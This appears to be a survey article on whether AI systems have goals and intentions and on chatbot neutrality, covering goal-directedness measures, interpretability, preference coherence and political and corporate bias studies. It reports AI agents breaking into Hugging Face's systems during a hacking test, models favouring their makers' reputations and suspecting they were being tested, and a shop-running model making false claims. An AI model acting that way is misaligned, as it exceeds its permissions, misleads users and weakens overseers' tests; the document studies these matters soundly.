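The measures are most useful for comparing particular hypotheses. They provide good evidence that the original CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin, which an observer who saw only the training levels could not have known. They are less useful for finding out whether a system has goals at all, because someone first has to choose which goals to consider. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose actions are fully predictable gets the highest possible score if its supposed goal is to do exactly what it does. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal, but if they leave out the outcome it really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

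*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) claims that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This claim calls for caution. The observer chooses the candidate goals and the test situations, but once these are fixed, the system's behaviour determines the score. If an agent keeps running past coins, "get the coin" will predict its behaviour poorly, whoever the observer is. Similarly, a physicist has to choose a frame of reference before measuring a speed. The analogy is imperfect, though, because physicists know how to convert speeds between frames, whereas nobody has a similar rule for converting scores between lists of goals.

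Even a simple device can get a high score. Suppose a room is too cold as often as it is too warm, and its thermostat always turns the heating on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. The goal of keeping the room at the set temperature then predicts the thermostat's choices perfectly, so it scores 1 bit per choice, as much as the mouse that always finds the cheese. This result is sensible if the score measures only goal-directed behaviour, but it does not support the idea that the thermostat wants anything in the way a person does.

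None of these behavioural measures shows whether a system represents its goal. Two programs that make the same moves in every level would get the same MEG score, even if one uses an internal map of the coin's location and the other looks up each move in an enormous table. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore looks for goal-related information inside the network as well as testing behaviour. It argues that behaviour alone could in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, for instance that the system pursues the goal perfectly in every new environment.

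Researchers who found such information inside an agent would still need to show that it guides what the agent does before concluding that it represents the agent's goal. They could, for example, change the internal state that carries it and see whether the agent heads somewhere else. The CoinRun critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, so someone who examined only the critic might have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

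## Language models and the objections to ascribing intentions to AI

Unlike the CoinRun agent, some systems built on large language models do something that looks much like planning. A coding agent may write a list of steps, work through them, and change the list when a test fails. Its users readily say that it intends to repair the program. Some philosophers think this could be literally true, while others reject it for reasons that have little to do with how well the system performs.

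### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network on text, often trillions of words of it. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give a high probability to "be". To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

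In posttraining, engineers train the base model on examples of good replies and then on people's rankings of its replies, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. Developers turn this assistant into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and letting it respond to the results.

### "It only predicts text"

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has called a language model "just a statistical algorithm", and many critics conclude from descriptions like this that language models cannot think or intend anything. Millière and Buckner call one version of this inference the "redescription fallacy". The inference leaves out posttraining, which rewards more than accurate prediction. Nor does the objective that shaped a system fully describe what the system does. For example, the best way to predict the last line of a proof may be to work out the proof.

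A second reply is that one behaviour can have several correct explanations. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, uses the example of how people detect temperature. A scientist can explain this by the firing rates of nerve cells that respond to warmth and cold. That explanation is compatible with the everyday one, that a woman opened the window because she thought the room was too hot. If describing her in terms of nerve cells is compatible with her having beliefs, describing a machine in terms of matrix multiplication does not by itself rule out its having them.

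*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) adds that a debunking explanation must be better than the mental one as well as incompatible with it. "It predicts the next token" fits whatever a model writes, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will write next. If we say instead that a model can work out what other people believe, we can expect it to solve unfamiliar puzzles about belief, and tests could show that we are wrong.

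We are often wrong about what a language model is doing. In an old riddle, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to a surgeon who says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. A critic can fairly say that they had memorised the answer instead of reasoning about the story.

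Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Failures can also have a superficial cause. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. One failure therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability, but to show that it has the ability, we need evidence that it can cope with cases unlike those in its training.

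The debunking argument is much stronger against a model's reports of its own feelings. People write constantly about being happy or afraid, so a model trained on their writing would produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Both Shevlin and Grzankowski and colleagues accept this. (Shevlin is one of those colleagues, so the two works are not independent.)

### "Its words mean something only to readers"

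Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, just as a person who knew no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition would lead only to more Chinese. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When one islander describes a new invention, a catapult, the octopus cannot give useful advice about it because it has never encountered anything similar.

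One reply relies on a theory of names that Saul Kripke made famous. Someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects today's use of the name to the man. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of our linguistic community. But Kripke thought that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name as the previous one did. If models need intentions before their words can refer, we cannot use the meaning of their words to show that they have intentions.

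Several philosophers therefore drop this requirement. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's text may inherit its meaning from human writing, much as a library book has meaning although the library has no intentions. They see a difficulty when a model seems to invent a name, perhaps for part of a picture it has drawn with typed characters. No earlier speaker used that name, so its meaning seems to require that somebody intended to name the thing.

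Whether a language model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether the model has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a person who knows no French might read French sentences aloud phonetically. We could argue about whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but nobody would doubt that she has beliefs. So showing that a model's words lack meaning would not settle what its internal states are about.

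### Five tests for internal representations

To study those internal states, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take five conditions from existing theories of representation and ask whether language models meet each one. Their claim is about activations, the temporary patterns of activity in a network as it processes a text.

| Condition | Theory it comes from | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about something | Dretske and other informational theorists | A second program can read the position on a game board from the network's activations |
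| The state affects behaviour | Jerry Fodor | Changing the activations changes the moves the network predicts |
| The state takes part in recognisable reasoning | Fodor | A network learned a general method of addition after first memorising sums |
| Relations among states mirror relations among things | Structural theories | GPT-3 could work out where unfamiliar colours belonged from a few examples of others |
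| A selection process gave the state its role | Millikan and other teleological theorists | Training keeps settings that reduce errors |

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves. They then trained a probe, a small program that takes only the network's activations as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

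A probe could succeed even if the activations recorded only the list of moves, because the probe might compute the board from that list. So the researchers altered the activations as if a piece had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the information the probe had found. The network's training had also included only games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, yet it did equally well with games that began with the fourth, which memory alone cannot easily explain.

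In another experiment, Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about artefacts and asked, for example, whether a bundle of cloth on a stick was a mop. Its answers depended partly on what the maker had wanted, but more on how the object was built and used. People had shown a similar pattern. However, Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to infer from these answers that GPT-4 has an internal model of how artefacts work.

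The case for representation is good, but the Othello network, which is not a chatbot, shows only that training a network to predict sequences can make it represent what the sequences describe, not that every large model does so. For commercial systems, Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers found that features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. They also report less favourable results. The Othello network may use thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and models that learned "A is B" have sometimes failed to conclude that B is A.

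Selection is the most disputable of the five conditions. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably doubt that this difference matters. It is harder to explain why training should give a state the function of tracking the world and not just the text. They answer that tracking the world may be a means of predicting text, as knowing some physics helps a reader predict a physics textbook. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière rely instead on posttraining, in which people prefer factually correct answers. On either view, a state could acquire its function without any engineer having planned it, as the pitch detector did in the imaginary coin-tester.

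### Why action is the harder question

A map represents a city but has no desires. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system needs stable dispositions to act, as well as representations, to have beliefs and desires. They find the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

They do not think it matters much that many models can only write. A person who could act only by sending messages might still have plans, and some models now control robots. In one study of economic games, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share when responding to an offer if it had earlier played the role of making one. Coding agents are more impressive evidence because they divide a task into parts, test their work and try again when it fails.

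Goldstein and Levinstein mention three reasons for caution about such agents. A user's instructions supply their goals, many start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions instead of one organised set of aims. The first reason seems weak, because a builder who puts up a wall on a customer's orders still intends to put it up. The lack of memory is not decisive either, because an intention can last for an afternoon. The possible lack of organised aims is a greater difficulty, since we explain an action by an intention partly because we expect the intention to settle other choices too.

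They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to ascribing intentions to language models, because a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate, short-lived agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Another is that a model pursues a single aim, such as pleasing the user, through all its different outputs, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

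The idea of short-lived agents is easier to test, because we can check whether an aim persists despite obstacles within one conversation. Unless somebody says in advance what would please the user, an agreeable answer and a blunt one would both count as evidence of a hidden aim.

### Evidence from inside and outside the network

Goldstein and Levinstein say that philosophers who think beliefs are internal states with the right causal role have an advantage with language models, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such evidence is too fragile to identify beliefs, desires or intentions unless researchers also study how a system behaves in many settings.

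Their argument about belief starts from Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, whatever she privately believes. Like a belief, this acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions. But it may end with the trial, whereas her belief should respond to the evidence.

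If a probe finds a pattern of activity that distinguishes sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false, the pattern could correspond to belief, only to acceptance, or to something else, such as what most people think. In one case, probes that had learned to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had not found a general representation of truth. Later studies produced better results, but Friedman and Duede say there is still no consensus about whether models have beliefs.

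Friedman and Duede find the same ambiguity in research on intentions. The philosopher Williams compared certain internal states of language models with Bratman's account of intention. These states can represent an abstract task and concern words at least ten tokens ahead. But when a model had apparently settled on "hat" as the rhyme for a couplet, the alternative "cat" still influenced its output. Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment an intention involves. Friedman and Duede point out that people also keep a second plan in mind and may carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. For example, a walker who intends to cross a pass may choose the path with a hut on it in case of snow.

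They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They conclude that researchers should vary a model's instructions, tools and conversation history, observe its behaviour, and use evidence from inside the model to explain the patterns they find.

This criticism is convincing against anyone who would read an intention directly from a pattern of activity. It is weaker against the Othello experiment, where the researchers changed an internal state and observed the effect on behaviour. Behaviour alone is ambiguous too, since a lookup table could imitate a planner. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are useful. They also think scientists can decide how far to trust a model while largely setting aside whether it has mental states, so their programme may not tell us whether a model has intentions.

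### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" to describe the character, just as we can say what Hamlet wants without supposing that the actor is Hamlet. They left open what lies behind the role. Shevlin develops their suggestion into the stronger view that models have no mental states and that talk of their aims is only a useful fiction.

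The idea explains some very odd behaviour. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The promise makes sense as something a human shopkeeper might say, but not as a plan the model could carry out, since it had no body.

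Shevlin's main objection is that a role normally has an actor. An audience can predict what Hamlet will do because a writer and a performer with real intentions have worked it out. If nothing behind a chatbot has beliefs or aims, we need another explanation of why treating it as a character works so well. One candidate is that the model combines fragments of human writing, as in the parlour game where each player adds to a drawing after seeing only part of it. Shevlin thinks this describes early base models well, since they drifted from one voice to another. It fits less well with an assistant that keeps one personality, takes in new information and cooperates with other systems.

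The objection is fair, although training on the work of many human authors could explain more of this success than Shevlin allows. It may help to separate what a model says about itself from what it does. If an agent is playing a cheerful programmer, its cheerfulness may be only part of the performance. But if it finds the fault in a program and tries repairs until one works, the repair is real. Calling the agent a role-player leaves open whether it was pursuing that outcome.

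### Whether models' preferences are coherent

If models have no stable aims, their choices should conflict with one another. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by repeatedly asking models which of two outcomes they preferred. They assumed that each outcome *x* has an average utility μ for the model and some random variation σ², so that

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

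where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. A model that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would not fit any set of utilities.

More capable models fitted the formula better. In the largest ones, the probability of a circular preference fell below 1 per cent. Some preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

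These results count against the view that models' answers are simply chaotic. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models expressed on cultural questions varied greatly with how the questions were presented. Answers can therefore be consistent within one format but change in another. People's stated preferences also depend on wording, so this does not show that models have no preferences. But inferring what a model would try to bring about from one questionnaire is risky.

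*Utility Engineering* presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not distort the utilities. But a model that always chose the first option would then seem to prefer each outcome half the time, just like an indifferent model. Even perfectly consistent answers would not amount to an intention, because a person can rank holidays consistently without planning to take one. A better test would be to give an agent the means to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly and check whether it uses them when the instructions, tools and wording change.

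Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin requires more for desire than for agency. He thinks a system can be an agent if it learns to choose outputs for what they help it achieve over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Many agents built on language models arguably meet the condition for agency, but most get their goals from designers and so don't have desires in this sense.

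### Intentions without consciousness

John Searle held that only a being capable of consciousness can have real intentionality. If he was right, neither an internal map of an Othello board nor a consistent set of choices would be enough for intentionality. The research on representations does not refute him, because it does not test for consciousness.

The usual reply is that we often ascribe mental states without settling whether they are conscious. Psychologists speak of unconscious attitudes and motives, and researchers explain insect behaviour psychologically without first deciding whether insects feel anything. Searle could answer that a person's unconscious motives belong to someone who is conscious at other times. That answer does not cover insects, but he could say that psychological explanations of their behaviour are only a convenient way of speaking. The dispute is therefore over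 whether a state's causes and effects can make it about something.

Shevlin sets this question aside and distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend partly on how the mind does something, from "shallow" ones. Mental imagery is a deep concept. Some people who report having none can still judge whether two rotated shapes match, and we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have an unusual kind. Nausea is also deep, and a machine without a body is unlikely to have it. Belief may be shallow, since we usually ascribe beliefs based on what people do and say over time. Shevlin suggests that models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with states that resemble human beliefs in some respects but not others. These states would cover almost every subject people write about, whereas those of a chess computer concern only chess.

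Grzankowski and colleagues defend a similar position, which they call modest inflationism. They would allow us to ascribe beliefs and desires to a model when it meets the requirements of a plausible, undemanding theory of those states, but they are much more careful about consciousness. One might object that this succeeds by changing the meaning of "belief". They reply that an internal state with content and the right effects on behaviour is a real kind of mental state, even if human beliefs involve more. The reply works only if such a state deserves to be called mental, which Searle would deny. Still, readers who know which sense of "belief" is meant will not be misled about what the model can do.

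Christian List (2025) draws on Dennett's intentional stance to argue that we should regard an AI system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to do so, and that its program need not be mysterious or unpredictable. On this view, whether a system has intentions is a question of evidence, but as with the thermostat, it is difficult to say when describing a system's aims explains more than describing its mechanism.

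### Who is to blame

Some people object to ascribing intentions to AI because it can obscure human responsibility. If a company says its chatbot "decided" to deceive a customer, it may sound as if nobody at the company was at fault. This worry is reasonable, and it would remain even if the chatbot really had decided to deceive the customer.

But an intention in a machine need not excuse anyone. If a dog that is known to bite attacks the postman, its owner is to blame even though the dog wanted to bite him, because the owner should have kept such a dog on a lead. In the same way, a model's makers have more to answer for if they knew of evidence that it pursues some harmful outcome and released it anyway.

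List had earlier compared AI systems with companies, which can act on aims that no single employee holds. Courts can hold a company liable and also punish a director. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or if someone has agreed to accept liability. The second arrangement answers the objection because victims would know whom to sue, regardless of what philosophers concluded about the machine.

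### What would justify the word "motivated"

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models were being tested for their hacking abilities when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked, not by a wish to steal the answers.

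METR's investigation covered the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. What an agent writes while it works is useful evidence, but it may not accurately report why the agent acted. Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of their own processes are often misleading, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the quality of a model's written reasoning may have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. Calling the agents "motivated" requires evidence of what they would have done in other circumstances.

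Researchers could adapt the test for Bob's burning garage by repeating the evaluation in a sealed environment, giving the agents one of the things they might have been seeking, and checking whether they still attack.

| What the agents receive at the start | They wanted to understand the scorer | They wanted the answers | They wanted a high score by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account of how the scorer works | Fewer attacks | No great change | Fewer attacks, if the account shows them how to score well |
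| The answers | No great change | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks |

The last column matters because understanding the scorer could have been a means to a high score. METR's statement would then describe the agents' immediate goal but not their final one. If neither gift made any difference, the attack might have been a habit that the situation triggered, and "motivated" would be the wrong word.

Results that matched one column across many versions of the test would justify using the word in the sense that modest inflationism allows. OpenAI could learn from them which change to the test was most likely to prevent another attack. They would not show that the agents felt curiosity, or that anyone could reasonably blame the agents instead of the people who built them and ran the test.

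## Chatbots instructed to be neutral

Developers often describe their chatbots as neutral, and the United States government wants to buy only neutral ones. "Neutral" here describes how a chatbot behaves, whereas the value-neutrality thesis is about whether artefacts contain values at all. Someone who accepts the thesis can still complain that a particular chatbot is slanted.

People can mean at least three things by a neutral chatbot:

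- *Even-handedness.* The chatbot treats rival views alike.
- *Loyalty to the user.* It serves its user's aims and not its maker's.
- *Non-influence.* It leaves its user's values as they were.

A chatbot can meet one of these standards, such as even-handedness, and fail another, such as loyalty to the user. Suppose Maria, a city councillor, asks a chatbot about a proposed tax on data centres, and it presents the arguments for and against equally well. She then asks about a report that the chatbot's maker overcharged another city. The chatbot advises her to ignore the report, although it would take the same report about a competitor seriously.

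A charity's chatbot might be both even-handed and loyal and still leave Maria, after a long conversation, caring more about her career and less about her constituents. If she asks for a speech against the tax and the chatbot writes a one-sided speech, it has served her aims. Whether it is even-handed depends on whether it would write an equally good speech for a supporter of the tax.

### The federal rules on ideological neutrality

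*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes admitting uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, describes models as "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs.

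The ban on building in such judgments does not cover judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A company can comply by disclosing, for example, its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The neutrality principle is therefore partly a rule about disclosure, and a company that was open about its chatbot's leanings might satisfy that part.

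The only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Supporters can say that models were slanted toward these ideas and that the order corrects this. Opponents can say that some of these concepts describe real things, so a model that avoided them would be slanted the other way. The two sides disagree about what counts as neutral, so an instruction to be neutral cannot settle the dispute.

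In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for bias test results. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

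Agencies have turned the principles into contract terms in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause that bars systems from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This covers more than the order's ban on intentional judgments, because a model with an unintended slant from its training text would break the clause. The department can withhold payment if a contractor does not correct such a fault.

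The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has moved in the opposite direction. Its draft clause of March prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies still objected to the "unbiased AI principles", among other things, after a revised draft in June.

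The GSA issued its current clause at the end of September 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause no longer bans ideological judgments and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. Contracting officers can already use the clause, which takes effect on 19 October.

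The executive order itself still applies to agencies. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the changes reflect how unworkable the order's requirement is, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Her complaint seems fair, because a contractor cannot reliably remove content that nobody has defined.

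### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers often test even-handedness with pairs of prompts. A tester might ask for one essay arguing that the Democrats have the better health policy and another arguing that the Republicans do. A grader, usually another language model, checks whether the two essays are equally thorough and well argued.

*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. The main grader was also a Claude model, and the test covered mostly American politics and single questions rather than long conversations.

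OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. But most people are not asking about politics, so this figure is little help in judging how ChatGPT answers political questions. All these models are now at least about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Paired prompts are a sensible way to detect unequal treatment, but someone has to decide which views to pair. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would be even-handed and misleading. Under the order's principle of truth-seeking, the model would have to treat those two views differently. A tester who leaves out such pairs has judged the question settled, and people disagree about which political questions are settled.

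Answers can also depend heavily on context. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which the framing of the questions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political test. A model that scores well under one framing may therefore not score well under another.

### Whether models play down their makers' controversies

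A chatbot could pass every test of political neutrality and still protect the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main experiment.

The researchers found most of the stories by searching two years of the *New York Times* and of Hacker News, a site where people share links about technology. A language model scored the stories for controversy and risk to the company's reputation. They added some stories that journalism and policy experts suggested, and others about the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because the search had found few about them.

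Each model discussed the stories in response to 25 kinds of prompt. Some asked whether an article was correct, and others asked how the user should change their dealings with the company. Other models then graded how favourable the answers were, without being told which model had written them.

Some companies' scandals are worse than others', and some models are gentler about everyone, so comparing scores directly would be misleading. The researchers therefore measured *partiality*, the extra favour that a company's models show towards that company after allowing for these differences. Suppose impartial models average 0.5 on company A's stories and 0.4 on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. If A's own models average 0.6 and 0.4, their gap is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so their partiality is 0.1.

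| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The maximum partiality, 1, would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Even xAI's figure is far below that, but no usable model would come near the maximum, and a much smaller effect could still matter when millions of people use the same model.

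In one example, a user had read that Grok consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, and asked xAI's Grok 4.3 whether to change anything in response. Grok answered that no changes were needed and praised xAI's transparency. A single answer proves little, because it might be a reasonable view of the story. The partiality appears only across many answers, so an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice it.

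The measure also does not show which answers were accurate. A model might have more information about its maker's side of a dispute than other models do, and some of its defence of the company might be true. This would still be a failure of loyalty if the model gave its users a less balanced picture of its maker than of other companies.

Finke and Casper offer three possible causes. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by training them on employees' writing. Or a model may have developed the aim by itself, which would require something like values of its own. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes, though the accidental explanation seems to require the fewest assumptions.

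Company documents can also give models competing instructions. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to privilege the company's interests when helping users, but also to be careful about harming the company's reputation. Finke and Casper suggest that models should disclose the conflict of interest, as Claude models did in a small fraction of the answers.

For all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may be solving the problem, or newer models may behave better when they detect a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included a suspicion of being tested, for example that the user was checking whether the model would accept a fabricated document about Anthropic.

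### Whether a conversation changes what people value

Even a chatbot with no political slant and no interest in the outcome might affect what its users care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 200 adults in the United States.

In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Every dilemma involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to other people. One was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner wanted to live.

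In the second round only, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the dilemma. AI models had also produced this text, so the experiment compares talking with an AI to reading AI-generated text.

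The questionnaire describes people and asks how similar each one is to the participant, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, because they wanted to know which values mattered more to that person than others. They then calculated

personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*) / 7 − (5*C* + 5*T*) / 10.

*O* is openness to change, *E* is self-enhancement (achievement and power), *C* is conservation (security and tradition) and *T* is self-transcendence (concern for others and the wider world). Each is weighted by the number of questions about it. A positive result means the participant prioritises personal values over social ones.

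The table shows how far each group moved towards personal values in the second round, compared with the readers. The effect size *d* is this shift divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much participants differed at the start.

| Chatbot | Extra shift in points | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Psychologists would call these small to medium effects. They are similar in size to those of earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to change people's values. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the readers, which by the formula accounts for more than half of the shift. Participants' raw scores for self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, hardly changed, but their other ratings rose.

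In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI. The differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that one conversation changes the balance between personal and social values for long, although a study of this size could miss a small effect. The results also don't show whether the shift faded with time or the new dilemma displaced it.

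A temporary shift could still have lasting results if a person accepts a job or ends a relationship before the shift fades. But the researchers did not score which choice participants recommended, so the study gives no evidence that the shift changed anyone's advice. They also did not study people who consult a chatbot every day. Repeated shifts might add up, or people might get used to them.

Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can have a longer-lasting effect if someone instructs it to influence people. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute conversations with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks. Neutral conversations produced no change.

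The cause of the temporary shift is also unclear. The people who talked to a chatbot spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round than the readers, and they had to put their thoughts into words. A conversation with a friend might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on values common in rich Western countries, which most of them draw on heavily. This is possible, but all three models moved people in much the same direction, so the experiment includes no comparison with a model that has different leanings.

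The result fits Verbeek's theory of mediation, according to which a device can shape a decision without recommending anything. A chatbot that only lists considerations still has to put them in some order and give each a certain amount of space.

### Bias and positionality

Calling a chatbot biased suggests that an unbiased version is possible. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake. A bias is a deviation from some standard. The law may set that standard for a hiring system, but there is no such standard when someone asks a chatbot for a story or for help with a dilemma.

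Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer the word "positionality", a term from feminist theories of knowledge for the position from which somebody speaks. Companies imply that their models speak from nowhere, and the writer Neuman has suggested that models might speak from everywhere, because they contain so many people's views. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model always speaks from somewhere. Particular people selected its training text, rated its answers and wrote its instructions, and the user's questions also shape the result.

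Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of a rule that people must use their real names online. An engineer could check whether software enforces the rule equally for everyone, but this would not settle what a real name is or whether the rule is a good idea. Another example is C4, a collection of web pages. Its makers tried to filter out harmful text, but they also removed text in African-American English and text about gay and transgender people. This example shows why Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the position that developers intend for a system from the one it takes in practice.

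One objection is that only a person can have a position, since a model has no life experience and nobody can hold it to account. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that models are not accountable speakers, but think the term is still useful because people treat models as speakers and often believe them more than they should.

The argument is convincing about even-handedness. People who disagree about which political views are reasonable will also disagree about what an unslanted answer looks like, and it would help them to know whose judgment a developer followed. The argument is less convincing about loyalty to the user. Finke and Casper had a clear standard, which was how the same models discuss other companies, and xAI's models departed from it. Saying that Grok speaks from xAI's position would be true, but it would make a fault that xAI ought to correct sound like a point of view.

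### A reply from the defender of neutrality

A defender of the value-neutrality thesis can accept all these findings. A butcher's scale that reads too heavy is biased, but any dishonesty is the butcher's. Similarly, a chatbot that plays down its maker's failures has a defect that engineers can repair. The figures for Alibaba, Google and Meta support this view, because they suggest that a company can build models with no detectable bias in its favour.

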